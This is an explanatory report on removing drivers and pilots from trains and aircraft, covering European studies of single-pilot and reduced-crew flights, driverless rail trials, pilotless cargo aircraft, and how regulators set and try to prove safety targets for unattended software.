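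In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Marc Ludwig, the head of its rail infrastructure business, says the project shows that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible". But the tests show only that a train can prepare itself, drive slowly over a short route and respond to obstacles at a test centre. We don't yet know how often it would miss a person or brake for no reason at line speed, in fog or snow.

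Much of the engineering also remains to be done. The independent assessor, TÜV Süd, reviewed only the early phases of the design. The partners specified a safe onboard computer powerful enough for obstacle detection but did not build one, and their system for diagnosing faulty sensors is a laboratory prototype. Siemens says the project laid groundwork for common standards and for approval, both of which are still to come.

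The next steps are likely to stay close to the depot. In a follow-up project that Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn announced in *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025), a person drives trains around depots by remote control while AI helps to spot obstacles. Claij's *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (2026) reports that the train builder CAF and the Dutch national operator NS tested an empty train in 2023 on a trip of a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station. It also reports trials of self-driving freight trains in Dutch yards and on the Betuweroute, a freight-only line from Rotterdam to the German border. Because it has no passenger trains, that line is more like Rio Tinto's railway than most of Europe's network is.

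## Why do airliners still need two pilots, and could cargo aircraft fly with none?

Airlines face much the same question about the second pilot as American railroads do about the conductor. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any propeller aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, an outline for new rules from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Aircraft manufacturers want the agency to relax this requirement on long flights. The agency insists that any new arrangement be at least as safe as the old one, so whoever wants to remove a pilot must show that safety won't suffer.

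### What aircraft can do without a crew

In Airbus's 2020 trials, an airliner taxied, took off and landed by itself, with test pilots aboard. Five years later, automatic taxiing and take-off were still research projects in cockpits with two pilots, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025).

Some aircraft already in service can descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, or steer away from a collision. A few small aircraft can also land themselves if the pilot is unable to fly or a passenger presses a button.

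Designers foresaw each of these emergencies and gave the aircraft a set response. Responses are harder to automate when the cause of a problem is unclear. If pilots smell burning, they may have to switch off part of the electrical or air-conditioning system, see whether the smoke clears, and try another part if it doesn't. A false satellite position can be even harder to handle, because the numbers look normal and no alarm sounds, so somebody has to notice that the position doesn't match other information. Even when the aircraft is working normally, a passenger may fall ill, and someone then has to decide whether and where to divert, given the weather, the runways and the nearest good hospital.

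Rutten and colleagues judged in 2025 that automation could not yet match a trained pilot in unpredictable emergencies. They reviewed published work and did not test a system themselves, so a manufacturer's test results could still prove them wrong.

### The two proposals and what they would save

Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would fly the take-off and landing together, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations (SiPO), which the agency treats as a possible later stage, would put only one pilot aboard. Manufacturers brought both ideas to the agency. Airbus presented eMCO in December 2022 as "an ambition for long haul flights", and Dassault and Embraer joined Airbus in the group that advised the agency's researchers.

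Europe already lets one pilot fly alone, in effect, for short periods. Under "controlled rest", the other pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up fully before resuming control. An eMCO shift would be longer, at about two and a half hours.

The savings would come from long flights, which often carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. If a pilot costs the airline $250 an hour (an illustrative figure), removing one from a 12-hour flight saves $3,000, or $10 for each of 300 passengers.

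But airlines would get that saving from eMCO only if regulators relaxed the fatigue rules as well as the two-pilot rule, so that two pilots could work a longer day. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that Europe's limits on flying time would stay as they are, and so expected no economic benefit, only the costs of new equipment, procedures and training. Under those limits, pilots would have more chances to rest but could not fly any further than they do now.

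Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would save a pilot on every flight, including short ones that carry only two, but there would be no second pilot to wake in an emergency.

### How the European study worked

The Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, and the consultancy Deep Blue studied both proposals for the agency from late 2022 to mid-2025. For eMCO, they described how two pilots deal with 25 situations, including a routine call to air traffic control and a fuel leak. They then reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments to find out how each situation would go with one pilot asleep.

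Some hazards were clear without a simulator. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Healthy pilots go just over two hours between toilet visits on average, which is less than one eMCO shift. A pilot who can't wait may have to leave the controls to a colleague who has only just woken up.

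Manufacturers propose to make up for the missing pilot with new equipment, including monitors that detect illness and systems that check the remaining pilot's work. They told the researchers that this equipment was coming but gave too little detail to assess it. The study is therefore mostly about flying today's cockpits with one pilot. The agency never intended to allow that, and its plan would restrict eMCO to aircraft certified for the purpose.

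### Two emergencies over the Atlantic

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain played the resting pilot, and the second pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. The captains waited awake in a briefing room or the building's coffee bar, and researchers brought them back about two minutes after the flying pilot called. To imitate the grogginess of waking, the researchers barred captains from helping or making decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

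In one test, a passenger fell ill off Portugal. Over 35 minutes the cabin crew reported a medical problem, then unconsciousness, a recovery and a heart attack. Four flying pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, while five waited until the heart attack was reported. One of those five headed for Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. He discovered the mistake only when he reviewed the decision with his captain.

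That illustrates why airlines want a second pilot to check decisions. But after returning to the cockpit, the captain of another crew also chose Lisbon at first, having overlooked a published notice. Two pilots can make the same mistake, though they are more likely than one to catch it.

In the other test, the aircraft lost one hydraulic system between Scotland and Iceland and a second as the captain sat down. Pilots flying alone gave the mental demand a median rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 in the medical test. The ratings ranged from 0 to 10, and two pilots gave the maximum. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning.

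In eight of the 18 runs, the flying pilot picked a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crews later changed four of those choices. Some flying pilots also hesitated to call for help. Almost all participants mentioned social pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, which is stronger when the colleague is the captain.

The captains did not fully follow the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, and many began helping early. Several pilots called the rule artificial. The early help probably made the flying pilot's job easier than it would be with a colleague who really was half asleep. It also suggests that an airline could not rely on such a rule in a real emergency, since a captain who is responsible for the aircraft is unlikely to wait before helping.

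The experiment cannot show how much worse one pilot performs than two, because no crew faced the same emergencies with both pilots at the controls throughout. Rutten and colleagues intended only to identify hazards, not to estimate how often they would occur.

### Waking up to an engine fire

Pilots did sleep in the second experiment, which Rutten, Fischer and colleagues ran in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig and described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (2025). The researchers wanted ten crews but found only five in ten months. They paid travel costs but no fee, the sessions started at 3 a.m., and the subject was politically sensitive among pilots.

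The participants had slept less than four hours on average before they arrived. At 6.30 a.m. the first officer reclined in a cockpit seat to sleep, wearing electrodes that recorded sleep, while the captain flew alone. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the full two and a half hours, and the same fire broke out 40 minutes afterwards.

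| Average time from fire warning to action | Colleague just woken (3 crews) | Colleague awake for about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the engine's fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clearing the warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot were almost as fast at the urgent steps. They took longer on the non-urgent step of clearing the warning, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. These results are mildly encouraging for eMCO, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. Speed also tends to recover sooner after waking than accuracy does, and following a written checklist for a fire takes less judgement than choosing an airport.

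The captain who stayed awake may be the bigger worry. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had nodded off. During the experiment, they could not have the coffee or food they would normally have used to stay alert. Because no comparison group flew in the usual way, we can't tell how much of their tiredness came from being alone and how much from getting up in the middle of the night.

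Earlier research found that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Shorter naps would reduce it but would also give less rest. The two first officers who had the full break slept for 99 minutes on average, and only one was clearly less tired than his captain soon afterwards.

### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Pilots also watch each other for signs of illness. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice the problem, and four minutes at most. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* describes how hard it is to match this with sensors. A sensitive alarm goes off too often, while a less sensitive one may not react until a pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. Chest electrodes measure the heart better than a camera does, but they are intrusive. Sunglasses and changing light can confuse eye trackers, and European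 privacy law restricts the use of medical data.

An airline could instead ask cabin crew to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapses at a random moment between visits, the average delay is seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague took in the simulation. Cabin crew might also miss confusion that another pilot would recognise. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

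Medical incapacitation is rare, at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in an estimate the agency cites. However, pilots surveyed for the study reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation about twice per thousand flight hours, a rate thousands of times higher. The survey did not define the term, and many respondents evidently counted tiredness. Even so, drowsiness is probably a much more frequent problem for eMCO than heart attacks.

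Accident records from the 1980s include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on American charter and other on-demand flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 recorded cases, Rutten and colleagues report. The contrast may be exaggerated, since a charter pilot who fainted and recovered might never appear in accident data. These aircraft also lacked the automatic landing systems now available.

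A second person also offers some protection against deliberate harm. In 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. The agency plans mental-health screening for eMCO pilots, but according to an estimate in its incapacitation report, aviation medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental-health problems because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences.

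### "Not demonstrated" is different from "unsafe"

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They were most concerned about detecting incapacitation, recovering from sleep and replacing the second pilot's checks. EASA adopted the conclusion but qualified it by noting that current cockpits were the reference and that it applied "within the limits of the research".

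The study did not settle whether eMCO is safe enough. Simulator tests with fourteen crews could reveal ways for things to go wrong, but they could not establish how often an airliner would crash. As with one-person freight trains, whether eMCO is allowed depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

eMCO should be compared with actual two-pilot crews, who aren't always alert and checking each other's work. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep, seen a colleague fall asleep or often worked below their best because of tiredness. If eMCO gave pilots more sleep before landing, that benefit would have to be weighed against the added risk during the cruise. The study could not establish whether pilots would be better rested.

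EASA has since turned its rule-making towards advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It wants a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness to be proven on those flights before anyone relies on it to replace a pilot. This is a sensible order, similar to Rio Tinto's decision to run its automatic trains with a driver aboard at first. The approach could also make eMCO harder to approve, because if the new equipment makes two-pilot flights safer, one pilot with the same equipment will have to match a higher standard.

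### Are the unions defending safety or jobs?

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The American union ALPA published a white paper in 2019 on "the dangers of single-pilot operations", and the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, has campaigned under the slogan "One Means None". They argue mainly that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if a colleague collapses.

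Pilots in the simulator experiments also worried that junior pilots, who learn by flying beside senior ones, would learn less if one of them was asleep. They feared that airlines would plan longer flights around eMCO rest. Waking a colleague early could then put the crew over its legal hours and force the aircraft to divert, so a tired pilot would have a reason not to ask for help.

The unions may be protecting jobs, since cutting a long-haul crew from three pilots to two removes a third of the flying posts on that route. If their argument is that more pilots are always better, it would also have justified keeping the flight engineer, the third crew member whom airlines have since dropped. Regulators already let small commercial propeller aircraft fly with one pilot.

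But manufacturers have a financial interest too, and the researchers with no flying jobs at stake identified largely the same hazards as the unions. The unions also asked good questions about the research. At a workshop in February 2024, Juan Carlos Lozano of the international pilots' federation IFALPA asked how the project could judge the risk of incapacitation without simulating it (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). He also pointed out that a real eMCO crew might include a first officer with minimal experience. The pilots who later flew alone in the A350 tests had between 3,200 and 15,000 hours, so the experiment didn't include the crews he was worried about.

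Controversy did affect how the agency communicated. Because the subject was so sensitive, the project stopped promoting its website, stayed away from conferences and social media, and made its final public event a restricted one with 28 participants (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). The agency was apparently wary of a public fight, but there is no sign that pressure changed the findings. Pilots' unions even helped recruit volunteers for the sleep experiment.

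### A technical obstacle, with a fatigue rule behind it

The study mostly supports the view that current cockpits need two pilots because the technology to replace one is still inadequate. The second pilot notices when the other is confused and checks the other's decisions. Nobody had shown the researchers a system that could notice confusion as reliably or check decisions as broadly.

The study is much weaker evidence for that explanation in future cockpits, because the researchers could not test the equipment meant to solve the problem. EASA had already said that cockpits would need to change, so it called the result "aligned with expectations". A manufacturer with a good monitoring system could therefore accept every finding and still believe that eMCO will work.

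Institutions hold back eMCO in two ways. The agency chose to require proof that it is as safe as the current arrangement in every situation, which is hard to show even if it is safer in some. Limits on working hours also remove most of the financial reward. Dropping the two-pilot rule would therefore not be enough for eMCO to spread, because airlines would also need working equipment and permission to schedule longer days.

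### From one pilot to none

An airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly itself, because that pilot might collapse during take-off. Rutten and colleagues conclude that it would need to complete or abort the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land without help. The pilot would mainly watch and make decisions when something unexpected happened. Once an aircraft can do all this, a remote supervisor might make those decisions from the ground, so going from one pilot to none may be technically easier than going from two to one.

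Remote supervision saves labour only if one person can look after several aircraft. A ground operator for every flight would cost about as much as a pilot and make communication harder. Suppose each aircraft needs a supervisor's full attention for 2 percent of the flight, at random times (both illustrative assumptions). If one person supervised five aircraft, two or more would need attention at once about 0.4 percent of the time, rising to about 6 percent with 20 aircraft. The real figure could be much higher, because a storm or a closed airport can affect many flights at once.

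The supervisor also depends on a radio link, often by satellite, to see the aircraft's condition and send it instructions. This link can fail, so the aircraft must carry a plan for continuing alone, and air traffic controllers must know that plan. An attacker might also block the link or send false commands. Ordinary flights already face jammed and faked satellite navigation signals, but their crews can look out of the window and talk to controllers directly.

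Pilots also look out of the window to avoid other aircraft. Airliners carry equipment that detects the transponders of nearby traffic, but a glider or an old light aircraft may not have a transponder. A pilotless aircraft needs radar or cameras to find such aircraft, and software that can tell them from birds and clouds. Avoiding traffic is easier at high altitude, where nearly all aircraft carry transponders, than around a small rural airfield.

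### Should freight go first?

Freight looks like the natural place to start flying without pilots, because no one would be aboard to be hurt in a crash. Aviation rules already give some weight to the number of people aboard. Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators accept single-pilot flights in small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

But a cargo aircraft with no one aboard could still kill people on the ground. In 1992 an El Al cargo jet crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam, killing the four people aboard and 39 on the ground.

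That accident was unusual, because most crashes kill few or no people on the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that a passenger jet crash kills 200 people aboard and an average of two on the ground. A freighter with nobody aboard could then crash about a hundred times as often before it caused the same number of deaths. But all of those deaths would be among people on the ground, whose risk would be about a hundred times as high. They get no special benefit from the flight and never agreed to the danger. Passengers in other aircraft would also be at risk, because colliding with an uncrewed freighter is as deadly as colliding with a crewed one.

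The argument for flying cargo without pilots is much stronger for small aircraft over thinly populated land. They do less damage when they crash, and removing the pilot saves more per tonne. A small propeller freighter may need one pilot for little more than a tonne of parcels, while a large cargo jet has two for about 100 tonnes. Pilots are a minor cost on the large jet, as crews are on a long freight train.

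Developers have started with small aircraft. In November 2023 the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aircraft widely used for parcels, for about 12 minutes with nobody aboard, while a pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. That June, the US regulator had accepted the company's certification plan, which sets out how it will prove that its system is safe. This was an early step and did not approve the system for flying freight.

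In Europe, Dronamics first flew its full-size Black Swan, a pilotless cargo aircraft designed to carry 350 kg, in 2023. In China, the state-owned manufacturer AVIC first flew one designed to carry about 700 kg in 2024, and the private company Tengden flew one designed to carry about two tonnes the same year. These first flights give little indication of how the aircraft would cope with lost control links, unexpected traffic or years of daily service.

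Regular freight flights on quiet routes could supply that evidence at modest risk. It would apply only partly to large jets, which fly into busier airports and can do far more damage. The European two-pilot rule covers large jets whether they carry passengers or cargo. eMCO would be harder to supervise on cargo flights because they usually have no cabin crew to check on the pilot.

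## How safe must an unattended system be proved to be?

To get a change certified, whoever wants it usually has to prove that it is safe. A system can therefore go uncertified because it is unsafe or because its backers cannot prove that it is safe, as with eMCO so far.

### Who must prove what?

European main-line railways have an unusually explicit procedure for assessing changes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires the "proposer", such as a train operator, track owner or manufacturer, to first decide whether a change is significant. The proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily the change could be monitored or reversed. It must also count recent smaller changes, which makes it harder to split a big change into harmless-looking pieces.

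For a significant change, the proposer lists the foreseeable hazards, chooses measures to control them and demonstrates that the measures work. An independent assessor checks this work, but the proposer can reject the assessor's conclusions if it records its reasons. The national safety authority can then generally demand more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, so part of the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. The burden does not shift this way when a big American railroad asks the FRA to allow one-person trains.

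### What counts as safe enough?

Regulators have several tests for residual risk.

| Norm | Test | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Add every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | British workplaces, including railways |
| At least as good as the existing system | Keep total risk no higher than on a comparable system | French urban and main-line railways |
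| European rail method | Follow an accepted code, match a proven system or estimate the risk | Main-line railways in the EU |
| Aviation's numerical target | Keep each catastrophic failure to about one per billion flight hours | Airliner design |

An English court explained the ALARP test in 1949, after part of a coal mine's roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Expressed as a formula, the test requires a company to adopt any measure that costs less than D × B, where B is the value of the harm the measure would prevent and D is a factor greater than one. As an illustration, suppose a better obstacle sensor would prevent one death over its working life, preventing that death is valued at £2 million, and D is 3. A railway would have to buy the sensor if it cost less than £6 million.

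ALARP sets no fixed level of safety that is enough, so a train that is already safer than its predecessor may still need the sensor. It is also hard to apply to software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is important for showing that a system's risk is as low as practicable, but is unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it is practical, a developer who only follows a standard may miss worthwhile improvements.

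The French test compares the overall safety of the new system with that of the old one. A driverless metro could therefore pass with more door accidents than a crewed one if it had enough fewer collisions to make up for them. How strict such a test is depends heavily on the baseline. Rutten and colleagues, for example, set a demanding standard by comparing eMCO with two pilots flying together.

The European rail method gives the proposer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. If a recognised code of practice covers the hazard, the proposer can follow the code and need not analyse the risk further. It can also compare the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe under similar conditions, and show "at least the same" level of safety. Otherwise it has to estimate the risk. If the failure of a technical function could directly cause an accident with many victims, the proposer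 can stop reducing the risk once it has shown that the function fails no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours.

The two easier routes don't work well for an unattended train on an open main line, because Europe has no agreed standard for GoA4 and the best-known precedent, Rio Tinto's ore railway, runs through much emptier country. The proposer therefore has to estimate the risk, which is the hardest route for new software.

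Aviation's target also comes from the accident record. Engineers took a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, and divided that tenth among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures. The result, one in a billion per flight hour, applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A contributor to the Fear of Landing blog post *The 1% rule and air disaster avoidance* points out that engineers could game this target by regrouping systems, but doesn't know whether they do.

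### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to prove that a system rarely fails is to run it and count the failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through it:

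e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A target of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly for 342,000 years. Fear of Landing puts a billion hours at about 13 years of the world's commercial flying at 2014 traffic levels, so the test would occupy every airliner in the world for about 40 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

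By the same formula, small trials also prove little. Even if all of the roughly thirty automatic landings in Airbus's test flights went perfectly, they show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one landing in ten would fail. Mining can provide stronger evidence. If 5,000 driverless trucks each ran for 6,000 hours a year (illustrative figures), a year without a death would show a rate below one death in 10 million hours, which is useful but still a hundred times higher than one in a billion.

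Testing would still take too long even if programmers fixed bugs along the way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. Between the first repair and the sixth, its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

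Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims about software reliability.

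### Where the second pilot enters the sum

Aviation doctors must also decide how much risk is acceptable, since any pilot might fall ill in flight. Many countries use the "1 percent rule", which lets a pilot fly an airliner if their chance of medical incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, explains the reasoning.

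The 1 percent rule for pilot illness starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in 10 million flying hours. *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans 2009), a presentation by ICAO's head of aviation medicine, allots a tenth of that risk to any single system, such as the engines, the weather or the pilots. Most of the pilots' share is for errors and a tenth is for illness, so illness may cause at most one fatal accident in a billion hours. The rule gets from 1 percent a year to that figure in three steps.

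1. A 1 percent chance per year, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is about 1.14 in a million per hour.
2. On a one-hour flight, only the first and last three minutes are critical. If incapacitation strikes at random, a tenth of cases fall in those minutes, or 1.14 in 10 million per hour.
3. The second pilot fails to take over safely in one in 100 of those cases, which leaves 1.14 fatal accidents in a billion hours.

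The second pilot therefore makes the flight about 1,000 times safer from this danger. The same pilot flying alone would exceed the target risk a thousandfold, and would need a yearly risk of about one in 114,000 to meet it. No medical examination could establish that a pilot's risk is that low, and ICAO's manual rules out applying the 1 percent rule to solo pilots on public transport flights.

The figure of one in 100 is based on a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984, in which about one incapacitation in 400 led to a crash. ICAO's manual uses the more pessimistic figure because crews in a simulator could anticipate trouble. *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, a presentation for the FAA by Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), updates some of the other inputs. With two-hour flights, only 3 percent of the time is critical, and the result falls to about 0.35 accidents in a billion hours. On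 those figures, a pilot with a 2 percent yearly risk of incapacitation, which Canada already accepts, would meet the one-in-a-billion target.

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas also identify a weak assumption, which becomes clearer when the sum is a formula:

accidents per hour = N × [P × a + (1 − P) × b]

*N* is the hourly rate of incapacitation, and *P* is the share of the flight that is critical. The chance that an incapacitation ends in a crash is *a* during the critical minutes and *b* at other times. The 1 percent rule sets *b* to zero, on the grounds that a healthy second pilot has plenty of time to take over.

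With eMCO, that colleague may be asleep. If one pilot flies alone for half the flight, staying within one accident in a billion hours would require the sleeping colleague and the automation to save the aircraft in all but about one in 570 cases of incapacitation. Even that would leave no allowance for accidents with other causes. It may be possible, because an autopilot can hold a cruising aircraft steady while someone wakes up. But *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) concludes that aviation medicine would first need a new way of assessing the risk. It adds that EASA's limits would exclude from eMCO pilots over 60 and those whose medical condition requires them to fly with a qualified copilot.

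A machine could also take the second pilot's place in this calculation. For a lone pilot with a 1 percent yearly risk of incapacitating illness, a backup that saved the aircraft 999 times in 1,000 would reduce the danger from illness to about one accident in a billion hours. By the same statistics as before, about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would demonstrate that reliability. The backup would have to notice that the pilot was ill, and it would not replace a colleague who catches mistakes. But a manufacturer can test it in a reasonable time because it doesn't have to meet the one-in-a-billion target by itself, as a machine that flies alone does.

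### How regulators get round the impossible test

Regulators approve critical software, so they must accept something other than three billion hours of testing. One substitute is design assurance, which checks how engineers built the software. For the most critical aviation software, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and their tests exercise every decision in that code. The European rail method sets numerical targets and also requires quality processes to control design faults. Nobody has measured whether such processes limit failures to one in a billion hours. The argument for them is that software built this way has a good record.

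Redundancy lets engineers reach a very low failure rate with less reliable parts. Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can do the job. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of failures disable both computers, the rate rises to one in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse. Two copies of the same program share every bug. Separately written programs may share some too, and Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could show that they fail independently at such low rates.

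The calculation is unnecessary when there is a proven reference system, which helps explain why a tenth driverless metro is easier to approve than the first. Under the European method, however, other countries have to accept an assessment only if the system will operate under the same conditions.

A narrower operating domain, such as a mine closed to pedestrians, makes safety easier to prove because it has fewer hazards. European rail rules similarly allow a less demanding target for equipment if an outside barrier, such as a fence, keeps overall safety the same.

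Regulators can also approve a system in stages, as with AutoHaul, which first ran with a driver aboard. As an illustration, a railway running 100 trains at that stage, each for 5,000 hours a year, would collect 1.5 million hours in three years. If there were no failures, that would support a claim of less than one failure per 500,000 hours. The other arguments have to close the gap between that rate and one failure per billion hours.

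### Why learned software fits badly

Engineers usually build obstacle-detection software by training a neural network on labelled pictures instead of writing rules by hand. This undermines most of the usual arguments that the software is safe.

Design assurance starts from a precise requirement, but nobody can fully describe what a person looks like in every posture, coat and snowstorm. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for checking autonomous systems. Testing every decision in the code also reveals little, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training. Retraining changes those numbers, so hours of testing on the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

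The numerical target is even harder to meet. At ten pictures a second, one failure in a billion hours is one in 36 trillion pictures. The task is easier than that, since the camera takes many pictures of the same obstacle and a single miss rarely matters. But the results from those pictures are far from independent. If the network doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair in one picture, it may well miss the same person in the next fifty. Adding a second network trained on similar pictures may not help much. Adding radar or lidar is better because it detects obstacles in a different way.

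Developers can test the software on simulated and staged scenes instead. ITF notes that this works for common situations but is harder for rare ones, for which there is little data. Manufacturers may also tune their systems to pass a known set of tests, so ITF wants authorities to keep updating the scenes and randomise them.

Another approach avoids relying on the neural network for safety. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a study that CLEARSY, a French engineering company, carried out for the International Union of Railways. A neural network proposes an answer, for example that the track ahead is clear, and a conventional program checks it against fixed rules about the track's width and curvature. Engineers then have to prove only that the checking program is safe. This suits rails, because their geometry is known in advance. It is less clear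 how such a program would detect that the network had missed a person, since people have no standard dimensions.

### What regulators published in 2025 and 2026

Aviation is further along than rail in developing rules for machine-learning software. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Its concept paper on AI adds "learning assurance", which extends design assurance to the training data and process.

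The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, so it does not offer a route to an empty cockpit. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was meant to add the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that its approach was "human-centred" (EASA, 2026). The third edition of its concept paper was still a proposal then.

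Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has chosen to adapt its existing rules. In January 2026, three government ministers asked it how it would enable safe innovation with AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan* (2026) commits it to applying current safety frameworks in a way that is proportionate and compatible with AI. ORR promised in a May press release, *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), to clarify the risks and its expectations by the end of September. Britain also still uses a version of the European rail method. *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, published by the rail industry's standards body, RSSB, is due for review towards the end of 2026, after an updated regulation comes out.

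ORR's approach is reasonable because ALARP applies to any hazard, whether a person or a neural network causes it. But a train builder cannot work out from a general duty to control risk how many pictures to test the system on, or which ones. Until someone settles that, each developer has to devise its own argument and hope the assessor accepts it.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

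European rail rules can hold software to a stricter standard than the driver it replaces. The Commission's regulation excludes human operators and their actions from its definition of a technical system, so a driver who watches the track never has to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. If software takes over that job, its failures count as technical ones, and the target can apply. Aviation's 1 percent rule treats people and equipment more alike. It limits fatal accidents caused by illness in a two-pilot crew to one in a billion hours, which is similar to the target for a part of the aircraft.

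The larger difference is in how much evidence is required. Someone who drives for an hour without a serious mistake has shown, statistically, only that they average fewer than about three an hour. Examiners accept so little evidence because the candidate resembles millions of other people whose driving record is known. A new program has no comparable group with a known record, so it is fair to require more evidence for it, at least until it has a record of its own.

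The public also seems to want machines to be safer than people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for respondents to tolerate the risk. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. The cars were hypothetical, and people may behave differently in practice. For example, passengers ride driverless metros every day, though few can know the failure rate.

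A machine that is safer than a human on average could still be unacceptable. Suppose automation cuts a railway's deaths from 100 to 80 a year but triples deaths among track workers, from 10 to 30. ITF therefore recommends comparing like with like and checking how the risk is distributed. The comparison also depends on which human is chosen, because a tired driver on an empty road is easier to outperform than a trained train driver whose signalling equipment enforces the speed limit.

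There are good reasons to be stricter with machines than with human drivers. Drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but trains running the same software share its flaws. A fault that appears only in heavy snow could affect a whole fleet on the first bad day of winter. Regulators also worry more about accidents that kill many people at once. The European rail targets allow a failure that would kill one person to happen a hundred times as often as one that would kill a large number. If the larger accident would kill ten people, its target allows a tenth as many expected deaths per hour as the target for the single death.

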